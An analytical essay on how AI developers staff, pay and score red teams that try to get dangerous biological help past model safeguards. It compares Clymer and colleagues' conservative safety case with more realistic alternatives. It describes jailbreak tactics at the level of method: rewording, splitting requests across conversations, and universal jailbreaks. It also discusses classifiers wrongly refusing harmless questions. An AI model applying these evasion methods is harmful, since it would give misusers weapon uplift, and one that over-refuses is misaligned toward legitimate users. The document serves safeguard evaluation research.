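# Red teams for AI misuse safeguards: hiring, paying and resourcing people to stand in for real misusers

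## What safeguard red teams test and whom they stand in for

A safeguard red team is a group of people whom an AI developer pays or otherwise rewards for getting dangerous help out of a model despite the measures meant to prevent it, and for safely showing the developer how they did it. The term comes from military war games, where the red team plays the enemy, and it reached AI through computer security. Developers use the results as evidence of what real misusers could manage. Real misusers will not volunteer for the test, so this evidence is useful only if the red team is a sensible stand-in for the ones the developer is worried about.

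In its 2026 risk report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, the AI company Anthropic describes a trial it ran with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use the internet but no Claude model, and the other had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The group with Claude scored 63% and the group without it scored 25%, a ratio of about 2.5. Every participant made critical errors, and the ratio was below the threshold of 2.8 that Anthropic had set. But Anthropic judged that it could no longer rule out the need for stronger protection, and since launching Claude Opus 4 it has required enhanced safeguards for models with similar or greater general capabilities. It then had to find out how much effort a person would need to get past those safeguards.

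### Safeguards and jailbreaks

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, sorts safeguards into three kinds. System safeguards stop people who can use the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards keep would-be misusers from using the model at all. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two kinds working over time.

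The most familiar system safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to turn down certain requests. Classifiers are separate programs that check what the user sends and what the model produces, and block whatever they flag as harmful. A developer can also review conversations after the model has answered, which allows slower and more thorough checks but is too late to stop the answer.

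Access safeguards include identity checks, which make it hard for a banned user to return under another name, and account bans for people who keep making suspicious requests. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) add that a human reviewer might report the worst cases to the authorities. Maintenance mostly means finding and fixing weaknesses, for instance by retraining the classifiers on known attacks. Many developers also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report weaknesses.

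These layers can depend on one another. For example, OpenAI has trained its model GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, according to the model's *Safety overview* (2026). All of this assumes that the developer runs the model on its own computers. If anyone can download the model, users can cheaply remove the refusals and switch off the other layers, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025.

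A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks people post online produce a single offensive or alarming answer, and these matter little here. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK institute's testing, Davies (2025) distinguishes them from universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak, which he likens to a recipe, is one method that keeps yielding accurate harmful information across many different requests.

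Definitions of a universal jailbreak differ. Clymer and colleagues require a procedure so simple that a person could apply it without thinking, and answers that match what the model would give without restrictions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) sets an easier test, in which red teamers look for one strategy that works on eight set questions, and an answer counts if it scores at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. Anthropic treats universality as a matter of degree, and considers a jailbreak more worrying the more kinds of request it covers and the less it reduces the quality of the answers.

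Anthropic cares most about universal jailbreaks because making a biological weapon takes months. It expects that a non-expert would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or longer, so a jailbreak that works only once would be little help. Anthropic says it is unsure of this, since someone might get a detailed plan in one sitting and carry it out alone. It has less confidence in its safeguards against that kind of misuse.

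Clymer and colleagues measure the effort of evading safeguards by plotting, for each red teamer, the number of harmful requests fulfilled against the time spent on evasion. If a red teamer works for thirty hours without a useful answer and then gets twenty in an afternoon, the curve stays flat and then rises sharply, which is a sign of a universal jailbreak. If the curve rises by only one answer every few hours, the safeguards can be evaded, but each answer takes the misuser another few hours of work.

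Published results are usually cruder than a curve. The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with an already public attack, but needed more than 7 hours and a new attack to break the second. The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. Times also vary a great deal within a single model. Davies reports that on one model, the team needed about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. Time is a rough measure, as he says, but it lets a developer consider whether a misuser would keep trying that long, which a bare report of success does not.

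### Testing the model and testing its safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do. In the trial with Claude Opus 4, which was a capability test, participants used a version without safeguards because refusals would have hidden what the model could do. Such tests aim to estimate uplift, the increase in a misuser's chance of causing harm that comes from access to the model, although a score on a written plan is only a proxy for uplift. A safeguard test checks whether safeguards withhold a dangerous capability that the model is assumed to have. The UK AI Security Institute already listed the two as separate areas of work in October 2024.

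CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, complained in 2025 that testers often use "red-teaming" and "capability elicitation" interchangeably. Anthropic's risk report, for example, describes under the heading of expert red teaming how staff of the consultancy Deloitte with experience in biosecurity held long conversations with Claude over three days and then gave their opinion of the risk. They used both the standard model and one that rarely refused, but their main task was to judge how useful the model would be to someone making a weapon. That task requires knowledge of biology, and it doesn't produce an estimate of how long the safeguards would hold.

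The two kinds of test depend on each other. Testers need to know what a model would have said without safeguards to judge whether a jailbroken answer is any good, so those in *Constitutional Classifiers++* begin by collecting answers from unguarded models. CSET suggests that every safeguard test should perhaps include an unguarded version for comparison.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that red-team exercises end once harmful content appears, and seldom establish what a motivated person could do with it or could have done with an ordinary web search. This is a fair objection to treating a red-team result by itself as a measure of danger. It has less force against the procedure that Clymer and colleagues propose, in which the developer first measures what the model contributes without safeguards, then uses the red team only to estimate how far the safeguards reduce that contribution.

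### The novice misuser

Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no experience in the field of harm and less than $30,000 to spend. They also use the phrase "lone wolf", and they count a project as an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Anthropic's description is broader. Its main threat model (a statement of who might cause which harm, by what route and with what means) covers individuals or small groups with limited resources, and its recommendations to the industry mention people with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. A biology graduate working with two friends could fit Anthropic's description but not the one used by Clymer and colleagues.

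Safeguard planning can focus on novices, the weakest adversaries, even though states have run weapons programmes. One reason is that state programmes already employ experts, while novices lack the expertise a model can supply. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was also worried about "novice uplift" from its coming models. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give well-resourced groups substantial help with novel weapons.

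The other reason is that someone who runs a stolen copy of the model has no classifier or account ban to get past. Anthropic believes its security would make it hard for most attackers to steal the model, but it excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that claim. Even a very good red team working on the public product cannot measure how hard misuse would be for an attacker with a stolen copy.

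The novice is not the right reference point for every harm. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra can, with suitable tools and access, find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. This would help a skilled criminal group as well as a beginner. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that every evaluation method carries assumptions about the threat actor, and that these limit what the evidence can support. A red team that is good enough for one threat model may therefore be far too weak for another.

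### Knowing the field and knowing how to evade safeguards

The definition of a novice covers money and experience in the field of harm, but not skill at getting past safeguards. A person who knows nothing about viruses can have spent years jailbreaking models as a hobby. Being "better than a novice" can therefore mean having more knowledge of the field or more skill at jailbreaking. Hiring biologists secures only the first, since even a professor of virology may never have tried to jailbreak a model.

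Safeguard tests often don't require the red team to have field knowledge. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the developer supplies the eight questions and an automatic grader scores the replies. A real novice has to work out which questions to ask and has no grader to flag wrong answers. Clymer and colleagues note that a novice who acted on wrong information would lose time. The red teamer's job is easier in this respect, and the developer should account for that when it interprets the hours the red team spent.

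Evasion skill also passes from person to person in a way that laboratory skill may not, because a novice can copy a universal jailbreak that someone else has posted. Anthropic thinks a misuser would most likely use a highly effective jailbreak that is already public. It considers a black-market purchase less likely, because the seller would have to keep the method secret from the company and the buyer would run an extra risk of detection. Anthropic wrote in the same report that it knew of no public universal jailbreak against its upgraded classifiers since May 2025. Its bounty and outside red teams had found private ones, which took longer to fix than it had hoped.

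It is less clear how far the model can make up for missing laboratory skill. Anthropic observes that experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how needed to make a written procedure work. Either way, a safeguard test should assume a novice who has whatever jailbreaks he or she can find, borrow or buy, and who is therefore a stronger opponent than a beginner without them.

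### Where the red team enters

The UK AI Security Institute sets out five steps for a developer that wants to evaluate its safeguards:

1. State what the safeguards have to achieve, preferably with the threat actors in view and any assumptions about them.
2. List the safeguards that the developer plans to use.
3. Gather and document evidence that they are sufficient.
4. Plan regular reassessment, since new jailbreaks keep appearing.
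5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them.

The red team enters at step 3, alongside other evidence such as automated attacks and tests on fixed sets of prompts. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a real improvement, but a refusal rate does not measure how long a determined person would need to find a way through, which a red team can help estimate. The red team may return at step 4, because a result from before release can go out of date.

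A red team's work also depends heavily on step 1. The institute describes naming the threat actors as a valuable addition to the requirements, but for a red team it seems essential. Without it, nobody can say whom the red teamers are standing in for or whether they were capable enough to do so.

The strength of the evidence then depends on whom the developer hires, what exactly it pays them for, and what else they stand to gain or lose, such as the value of shares in the company. It also depends on how much time, money, access to the model and information about the safeguards the developer gives them. The choice of whom to hire matters because one person's result may not show how long another would need. The UK institute's expert needed seven hours to develop an attack. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar one, but it does not estimate how much longer.

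There are two main views on how to handle that gap. One is that red teamers should be stronger than the misuser, so that the estimate is conservative, meaning more likely to overstate the risk than to understate it. Clymer and colleagues take this view in their safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system's risk is below a stated level. The other view is that red teamers should resemble the misuser as closely as possible, so that the estimate is close to the true risk.

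## The case for red teamers stronger than the misuser

A developer can measure how long a skilled red teamer needs to get past its safeguards, but not how long a real misuser would need. If the red teamer is better at evasion than the misuser, tries as hard, and has at least as much money, access and information, then the misuser should need at least as much time. The developer can draw this conclusion without knowing how good misusers are, as long as it knows that its red team is better.

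This argument is appealing because a red teamer stronger than the misuser tends to overstate the risk rather than understate it. Suppose novices need 20 hours of evasion for each harmful answer and a very good red teamer needs 4. The developer will overestimate the risk and perhaps spend more on safeguards than it had to. If novices instead need 4 hours and a weak red teamer reports 20, the developer may release a model that is much more dangerous than it believes. When the harm is a biological attack, underestimating the risk is by far the worse mistake.

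In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues made the fullest case for using red teamers who are better than the novices they stand in for. *Safety Cases* (2024), an earlier paper by Clymer and three other co-authors, asked only that the red team be "sufficiently competitive" with malicious users, given their likely resources and motivation.

Clymer and his co-authors want a red team that is stronger than the misuser from the start, while Google DeepMind and the US standards agency NIST suggest compensating for ways the red team may be weaker, most obviously in the time it has. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind proposes to give its red team extra advantages because a bad actor might put in much more effort. The company might, for instance, tell the red team everything about the safeguards or loosen their thresholds. NIST's draft guidance, *Managing Misuse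 Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), advises developers to compare the red team's expertise, resources and time with those of the threat actor. Developers can make up for any shortfall by giving the red team more access to the model or by splitting a hard task into parts.

### What the claim rests on

The safety case sets out to show that an AI assistant does not raise expected harm above a threshold, T. Part of the argument is that the main safeguard test is conservative. For that to hold, the harmful requests have to resemble those a misuser would make, the safeguards in the test must be no stronger than those in the released product, and the AI model must behave the same way in both settings. The remaining condition concerns the red team, and Clymer and colleagues label it claim C2.2.1.4. Individual red teamers must be "more competent on average than individual novice misuse actors",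 competitively resourced and well incentivised. The paper offers five pieces of evidence for this:

1. The developer does not train its safeguards on the red team's queries, except through the routine patching that would also follow a real user's jailbreak.
2. It hires contractors for their technical credentials in evading safeguards.
3. It pays them large sums for evasion that matches the threat model, which includes avoiding the monitoring that would get an account banned.
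4. They have no other incentive that might work against the task, such as equity in the company.
5. They have at least the resources and information that a novice would have.

Without the ban on training, the other four parts of the claim could mislead. If a developer retrains its classifiers on everything its ten contractors try, the classifiers become very good at stopping those ten. The contractors then report needing more hours to get through, but a stranger with different habits may get through as easily as before.

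The developer in the paper is hypothetical, so all five items describe what a developer should be able to show. A real one could document most of them with contracts, payment records and training logs. Those records would show how it set up the test, but not whether its red teamers evade safeguards faster than novices do, which is the central claim. The paper assumes, without testing, that people hired for their credentials will be at least as good at jailbreaking as any novice the developer needs to worry about, and that large payments produce full effort. A direct test of skill would give novices and red teamers the same requests to get past the same safeguards and compare how long they take.

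The closest evidence on novices comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave biology novices difficult questions relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and let some participants use leading AI models from mid-2025. Of those with model access, 89.6% did not indicate any difficulty overcoming safeguards.

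That figure doesn't settle whether red teamers are faster than novices. The researchers drew it largely from what participants wrote about their work, and a person who met no refusals would have had nothing to report. The questions came from benchmarks, so many may never have triggered a safeguard. No one timed experienced red teamers on the same tasks. Differences in skill matter most where safeguards are strong, since almost everybody gets through weak ones, and the study didn't measure how novices do against strong safeguards.

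### From a set of requests to a curve

To begin the test, experts on the threat model write a set of harmful requests covering each stage of the route to harm, in roughly the proportions a misuser would need. If any of these requests are too dangerous to show to a red team, the developer can use milder substitutes, provided it can show that its safeguards refuse them just as thoroughly. The developer keeps the set away from the staff who build the safeguards, so that they cannot tune the safeguards to it.

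Each red teamer then tries to get the information that would satisfy the requests. Red teamers can reword a request, break it into pieces, spread it over many conversations and submit whichever parts of the replies they like. A grader scores each submission from 0 to 1, where 1 means the submission is as helpful as the answer the same model gives without safeguards. In the version Clymer and colleagues choose, the red teamers don't know the right answer in advance, but they see their score and can submit again after a short wait.

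They discuss a stricter version and a more generous one. In the stricter one, the developer penalises every wrong submission heavily, which puts the red teamers closer to the position of a novice who loses weeks by acting on bad information. In the more generous one, the developer gives the red teamers the correct answers beforehand, so they can see at once where a reply goes wrong. The generous version suits a test that runs for months, because red teamers who meet the same requests again will know the answers anyway.

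How answers are graded affects which safeguards get credit. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible but wrong answer may deter a misuser better than a refusal, since the misuser can spend a long time following it. A red teamer who sees a low score drops the wrong answer immediately, so a developer relying on misleading answers would get almost no credit for them in this test. This errs on the side of caution, as does letting red teamers take the requests in any order and start with the easiest.

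In the main test, the developer doesn't ban red teamers' accounts, but tells them when it would have and adds the time needed to replace the account to their record. Repeated bans would make them spend much of their time getting new accounts, and the results would be erratic. A second red team estimates the replacement time by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods that nobody can ask a contractor to use. If replacing an account takes two days and a red teamer would have lost three accounts, the developer adds six days.

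Patching creates another mismatch between red teamers and misusers. The hypothetical developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly detected jailbreaks. A novice with a universal jailbreak might use only a few answers a day, because the rest of the project takes time, and could find that the jailbreak no longer works the next morning. A red teamer could use the same jailbreak on every request in a single afternoon. During red teaming, the developer therefore patches after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. Experts in the example judge that a novice could benefit from at most three fulfilled requests a day.

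The result is one evasion cost curve for each red teamer. The developer combines the curves into a single distribution of the number of requests fulfilled for a given amount of evasion time, then extrapolates it to more hours than any red teamer worked. The extrapolation is easy to get wrong, because a trend fitted to the flat part of a curve would not predict the sharp rise that follows when someone finds a universal jailbreak. Clymer and his co-authors recommend cautious extrapolation methods for developers that test only at intervals, but they prefer continuous testing.

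### The uplift model

Sometimes a curve needs no further analysis. If getting an answer out of the AI model takes longer than the answer would save, a misuser gains nothing from trying. In less clear cases the developer has to decide how many hours are enough. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that red teaming can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. The uplift model of Clymer and colleagues is an attempt to make that connection. It converts hours of evasion into expected harm per year:

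R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

Here R_post is the risk with the safeguarded assistant available, a is the expected number of attempts in a year, and D is the expected damage if one succeeds. The function f(t) describes persistence, or how the time misusers are willing to put in varies among them, and p_post(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the misuser puts in time t. The integral weights that chance by the share of misusers who put in each amount of time, which gives the average chance of success per attempt. Multiplying by a gives the expected number of successes in a year, and multiplying that by D gives the expected damage.

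Experts on the threat model estimate a, D and f(t). The red team's results enter only through p_post, by way of another equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The function p_pre gives the chance of success with an AI model that has no safeguards. Q is the number of harmful requests a novice makes per day with such a model, so r requests take r/Q days. E(r) is the total time spent evading safeguards to get those r requests answered, and it comes from the evasion cost curves. The equation means that a novice who has worked for r/Q days and spent a further E(r) on evasion is as likely to succeed as one who worked for r/Q days without safeguards. It treats safeguards only as a source of delay, which lowers the risk because some people give up before they finish.

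To find the uplift, the developer subtracts R_none, the risk that would exist if nobody had the assistant. The paper's second equation, which defines R_none, mistakenly contains p_pre, the chance of success with the unguarded assistant. Under the paper's definitions, it should contain p_none, the chance of success with no assistant, which the paper defines but never uses in an equation. Safeguards can only slow a misuser down, so p_post is never higher than p_pre, and the equation as printed could never give an uplift above zero, however poor the safeguards were. Replacing p_pre with p_none makes the subtraction work as the paper describes.

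### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A misuser's plan needs 60 harmful answers, and without safeguards he can use 2 a day, so the plan takes 30 working days. A fully motivated red teamer needs 4 hours to get around the safeguards for each answer. That adds 240 hours, or 30 days of 8 hours, so the plan takes 60 days. A half-hearted red teamer reports 12 hours per answer against the same safeguards, which adds 90 days and brings the total to 120.

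Suppose also that how long misusers keep trying follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days. The share still trying after t days is then e^(−t/60).

| Evasion time per answer | Length of the plan | Misusers who last long enough |
|---|---|---|
| None (no safeguards) | 30 days | 61% |
| 4 hours | 60 days | 37% |
| 12 hours | 120 days | 14% |

If the misuser's plan needs all 60 answers, and has a fixed chance of working once they have them, the risk is proportional to the last column. The half-hearted red teamer makes that risk look about 2.7 times smaller, even though the safeguards are the same. This is why the claim about the red team covers effort as well as skill.

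Subtracting the success rate without AI makes the distortion larger. Suppose the same plan would take 180 days without AI assistance, and 5% of misusers would complete it. The true uplift is then 37% minus 5%, or 32 percentage points. The result from half-hearted red teaming implies an uplift of 14% minus 5%, or 9 points, which is less than a third of the true figure.

The size of the error also depends on how persistent misusers are. If they persist for an average of 30 days instead of 60, the same poor red-team effort makes the risk look about 7.4 times smaller than it is, compared with only 1.4 times if they persist for 180 days. So the quality of the red team matters most when the developer is counting on misusers to give up early, and experts have to guess the rate at which they give up.

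Experts have a mixed record of predicting how novices will perform. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), an eight-week trial of laboratory work, assumed in its design that 18.8% of novices with only the internet would complete the core tasks, and 40.4% of those with AI models. In a separate survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12.0% and 27.0%. The protocols proved considerably harder for novices than expert consultation and pilot testing had suggested.

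Overestimating novices' success without AI can lead a developer to underestimate the danger an AI model adds, even in a risk model meant to be cautious. Uplift is the difference between the risks with and without the AI model, so if experts set p_none too high, the developer subtracts too much.

Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They list six assumptions and say that some are false, though they think all can be made conservative. For example, they assume that attempts are independent of one another, and that a novice facing safeguards makes the same requests in the same order as one facing none.

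One of their precautions seems to work against its purpose. To stay conservative, they advise setting Q, the number of requests per day, at the upper end of what a novice could use. That suits the patching rule, because a red teamer gets more out of each jailbreak before the patch arrives. In the equation for p_post, however, a high Q appears to make the result less cautious. Suppose experts are confident that the plan takes 30 days with an unguarded model, but set Q at 4 when the true figure is 2. The equation then gives 120 answers needed and 60 days of evasion. The plan takes 90 days, and the share of misusers who finish it falls from 37% to 22%. A developer that wants a cautious result from this equation should use a low Q, or estimate the number of answers the plan needs directly.

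### The rare gifted novice

The claim is that red teamers are more competent "on average", which can be true even if the misusers who matter most are better than the red team. Suppose the invented plan faced much stronger safeguards, and the red teamers needed 40 hours per answer. The plan would then take 330 days, and only about 0.4% of misusers would last that long. Suppose also that 19 in 20 novices are worse than the red team and need 60 hours per answer, while the other one is gifted at jailbreaking and needs only 2 hours.

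The average novice in this example needs about 57 hours, so the claim is true as written. But the gifted novice finishes in 45 days, and 47% of misusers would be willing to spend that long. About 2.4% of all novices finish, almost six times the developer's estimate, and nearly all of those who finish are gifted. Better safeguards make this problem worse, because they stop ordinary novices and leave gifted ones as most of the remaining risk.

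Novices who are skilled at jailbreaking plausibly exist, since the definition of a novice doesn't cover that skill. Zhang and colleagues included expert red teamers among the participants they classed as biology novices. People who know they are good at jailbreaking may also be more likely than others to try to misuse an AI model, which would make them more common among misusers than in the general population.

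A stronger claim would be that, for any amount of time, the proportion of red teamers who have obtained a given number of answers is at least as high as the proportion of misusers who would have. The method allows for this because it keeps a separate curve for each red teamer and treats evasion time as a distribution. A developer worried about gifted novices can give extra weight to its fastest red teamer.

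The team still needs to include such a person. Even if one potential recruit in twenty had this talent, a team of ten would have nobody with it about 60% of the time. A public bounty draws on many more people, which is one reason to add one to a group of contractors, as Clymer et al. do.

### One jailbreak for everybody

Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak that novices can copy, a misuser's own skill no longer matters. A novice can then need less time per answer than the red teamer's 40 hours. In the example with the stronger safeguards, evasion time drops to almost nothing, the plan takes 30 days again, and the share of misusers who finish it rises from about 0.4% to 61%. The assumption that attempts are independent also fails, because every misuser benefits on the same day.

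Clymer and colleagues reply that the red team should be able to copy it too. In their proposal, the developer tests before release and releases nothing whose estimated risk is above the threshold. The red team keeps working after release, for months if necessary. It watches the places where misusers would look for jailbreaks and has about as much money to buy them as a novice would. When a jailbreak starts to circulate, the red teamers' own curves jump, and so does the estimated risk. As long as the red team finds the jailbreak as early as misusers do, the original argument holds again.

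*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the safety case, goes beyond the regular reassessment in its five steps and describes a continuous signal of risk, which a bounty programme could supply. Testing every six months would not be enough to support the argument, because a jailbreak could circulate for most of the time between tests.

Once the signal rises, the developer has one month to reduce the risk by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the assistant. The paper describes this one-month limit as arbitrary and uses a simulation to check whether it is short enough. In the simulation, misusers start their attempts at random times, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak defeats every safeguard. From then on, misusers keep their progress and continue at the speed of someone with an unguarded model. With the paper's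 example settings, the annual risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a month is fast enough.

That result depends on settings that another developer would have to justify for its own case, and on the assumption that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts. If news of a working jailbreak persuaded more people to try, the risk would probably cross the threshold sooner.

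A month can also be too slow to stop a particular misuser, even when it is fast enough on average. Someone in the invented example who already has 30 of the 60 answers when the jailbreak appears needs only 15 more working days, or about three weeks. This is consistent with the safety case, which limits expected harm over many attempts rather than the harm from each one.

The argument is unclear about when the month begins. In the summary, it starts when the developer sees risk rising towards the threshold. In the full version, it starts when the developer sees risk above the threshold, which would permit up to a month of unacceptable risk. The summary's wording fits the rest of the case better, since the developer is supposed to forecast risk a month ahead and act on the forecast.

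Under either wording, the developer doesn't have to act until it notices the jailbreak. The red team may never learn of a jailbreak that its discoverer keeps secret or shares with only a few friends, unless a member finds the same method independently. Even a developer that notices a jailbreak may not fix it in time, as Anthropic's slow fixes for private jailbreaks suggest. It would then have to restrict access to meet the limit, which is a much more demanding commitment than patching a classifier.

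For some harms, no response time would be short enough. A misuser who needs only a handful of answers, or who can act within a few days, may do the damage before anyone notices a change in the curve. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem.

### When caution adds up

Most of the method's simplifications make the red team's task easier than the misuser's. Red teamers choose the easiest requests first, see a score after each submission, and have more skill and perhaps more information. Each simplification is defensible by itself, but the effects multiply. If each of those four advantages halved the evasion time, a novice who needed 16 hours per answer would appear to need only one. In the invented example, the estimated share of misusers who complete the plan would then be 54%, when the true share was 8%.

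Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations this cautious risk "crying wolf" and burdening AI companies needlessly, and they call reliable but less conservative evaluations an important area for future work. Until developers have them, a company whose estimate exceeds the threshold will find it hard to tell whether its AI model is dangerous or its test is too pessimistic. Under the paper's rules, the company would have to hold the model back either way.

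## The case for red teamers who resemble the misuser

The opposing view starts from the "crying wolf" problem that Clymer and colleagues concede, which is that a cautious test can make a well-protected AI model look dangerous. This gives developers a reason to want a more accurate test. The obvious way to get one is to make red teamers more like the people they stand in for, with about the same skill, patience and resources.

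Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) give this view some support in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*. Writing for Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, they argue that red teaming should follow realistic threat models and what real attackers might do. For a chatbot, this means testing long conversations as well as single messages. It also means limiting how many queries testers can send, because a real developer can patch weaknesses and ban accounts.

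They advise researchers to account for differences in resources, skill and motivation between red teamers and real attackers, and an expert red team leaves a large difference in skill. They don't say red teamers should be novices, though, and realism can call for a stronger attacker. For example, they think a realistic test should allow retraining if the attacker would have a copy of the model.

### What an expert's success leaves open

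The time an expert needs to get a harmful answer is at best a lower limit on the time a novice needs. If an expert needs 4 hours, a novice might need 5 or 500. The developer doesn't need to know more if the lower limit is already high enough to keep the risk acceptable, but otherwise it still doesn't know whether real misusers would get through.

This matters most when a developer has to choose between safeguards. The invented plan from the previous section needs 60 answers and 30 working days with an unguarded model. Suppose again that misusers persist for 60 days on average, and that two sets of safeguards both add 4 hours per answer for an expert, but the first adds 6 hours for a novice and the second adds 20. With the first set, the plan takes a novice 75 days, and 29% of misusers last long enough. With the second, it takes 180 days and 5% do. A red team of experts would report the same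 result for both sets, and the developer could easily choose the worse one because it was cheaper to run.

Such differences are plausible because safeguards rely on different obstacles. Some obstacles are hard only for people who don't know how others have evaded similar safeguards. Others, such as waiting for a new account, may delay experts and novices about equally.

Success rates can mislead in a similar way. Wang and his co-authors point out that a red team that tries only one jailbreak, and succeeds, would report that the safeguards failed 100% of the time. If it had also tried 99 jailbreaks that didn't work, it would report 1%, although the model would be just as vulnerable. Measuring the time spent on evasion avoids part of this problem, but that time still depends on who does the evading.

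### The cost to legitimate users

Clymer and colleagues mention the burden that overcautious tests place on AI companies, but users may bear much of it. A developer whose expert red teamers keep getting past its classifiers will be tempted to make the classifiers stricter, and stricter classifiers tend to block more harmless questions. If people ask a model a million harmless biology questions a day, raising the share wrongly blocked from 0.1% to 1% blocks 9,000 more questions every day. If the old setting already made nearly all novices give up, the extra blocks hinder students and researchers for almost no gain in safety.

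METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, expects wrongful refusals of scientific questions to matter more as AI becomes more useful for science. It suggests deploying safeguards before they are urgently needed, so that developers can use customer feedback to reduce these errors.

A developer with a high risk estimate doesn't have to block more questions, however. It could improve its identity checks, or give verified university researchers access that other users don't have. Such access would help a professional virologist, though probably not a school pupil with a question about viruses. And when the possible harm is a biological attack, blocking thousands of questions a day may be justified.

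Supporters of realism can reply that nobody can judge whether the benefit justifies the drawbacks without a reasonable estimate of the benefit. A limit that the developer knows is too pessimistic, by an unknown amount, is a poor basis for comparing the two. I find this the most convincing part of the case for realism, although it supports adding a second estimate alongside the cautious one more than replacing the cautious one.

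### Making the test more realistic

A developer can make a test more realistic without changing who is on the red team. Clymer and his co-authors describe several ways to do this. The first is to choose among the three scoring versions from the previous section.

| Does the red teamer know the answer in advance? | What happens after a wrong submission? | Main gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | A heavy penalty | Closest to the position of a novice, who loses time by acting on bad information | Stops working once red teamers learn the answers |
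| No | No penalty, but a wait of about five minutes before the next attempt | Cautious, with no penalty to set | The score reveals errors that a novice might miss |
| Yes | No penalty | Still works when red teamers meet the same requests again | Least realistic, since red teamers can see exactly where the model goes wrong |

The version with a penalty is the most realistic, but it is hard to sustain because red teamers learn the answers over a long test. They may also find them online if the developer uses milder substitute requests. Giving everyone the answers avoids this, but a red teamer could then put the answer into the prompt and get the model to repeat it, so the developer has to detect and forbid that.

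Somebody also has to decide how large the penalty for a wrong answer should be. Suppose a red teamer spends 6 hours on a request and gets it right on the third submission. Without a penalty, the developer records 6 hours. If experts judge that each wrong answer would set a novice back a working week of 40 hours, the developer records 86 hours. Only 6 of those hours were measured, and the other 80 are the experts' guess about the time lost to two mistakes.

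The penalty also makes the red teamer's knowledge of the field matter more. A trained virologist may spot a wrong answer before submitting it, but a novice could not. The most realistic scoring therefore works best with red teamers who know little biology, even if they are very good at evading safeguards.

The order of requests offers another way to make the test more realistic. In the main version, red teamers can start with whichever requests are easiest, while a misuser has to obtain answers in an order that suits the project. Clymer and colleagues suggest three alternatives:

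- **Random order.** The developer assigns each red teamer a fixed random sequence. This is simple, but the sequence could turn out harder than a misuser's, and the test would then understate the risk.
- **The misuser's order.** Experts sort the requests into the stages of a project, and red teamers work through them in sequence. This is more realistic but takes more work on the threat model. Some red teamers should start at later stages, so that the test covers those requests too.
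- **Free choice, scored by the weakest stage.** Red teamers choose their own order, but their score is the lowest number of requests they fulfilled in any one stage.

Under the last rule, a red teamer who fulfils 20 requests in one stage, 15 in another and 1 in a third scores 1 instead of 36. This makes sense if a misuser needs help with every stage. If the misuser could get through the third stage with a textbook, the score would make the safeguards look much better than they are.

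All these changes replace a deliberately pessimistic assumption with an estimate of how misusers behave. The result is more accurate if the estimate is good, but the developer can no longer be sure whether any error overstates or understates the risk.

### Recruiting actual novices

The most direct way to learn how novices perform is to recruit some. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* shows how much work that can take. The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods, and randomly gave about half of them access to leading AI models as well as the internet. Participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions, where they worked on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using materials chosen to be safe.

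The models ran without safety classifiers, and the researchers measured success in the laboratory rather than time spent on evasion. The trial is therefore evidence about uplift, but not about how long novices would need to get past a developer's full safeguards. It is still a useful guide to what a large study of novices involves.

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI access cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

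After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task. The range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, meaning no effect.

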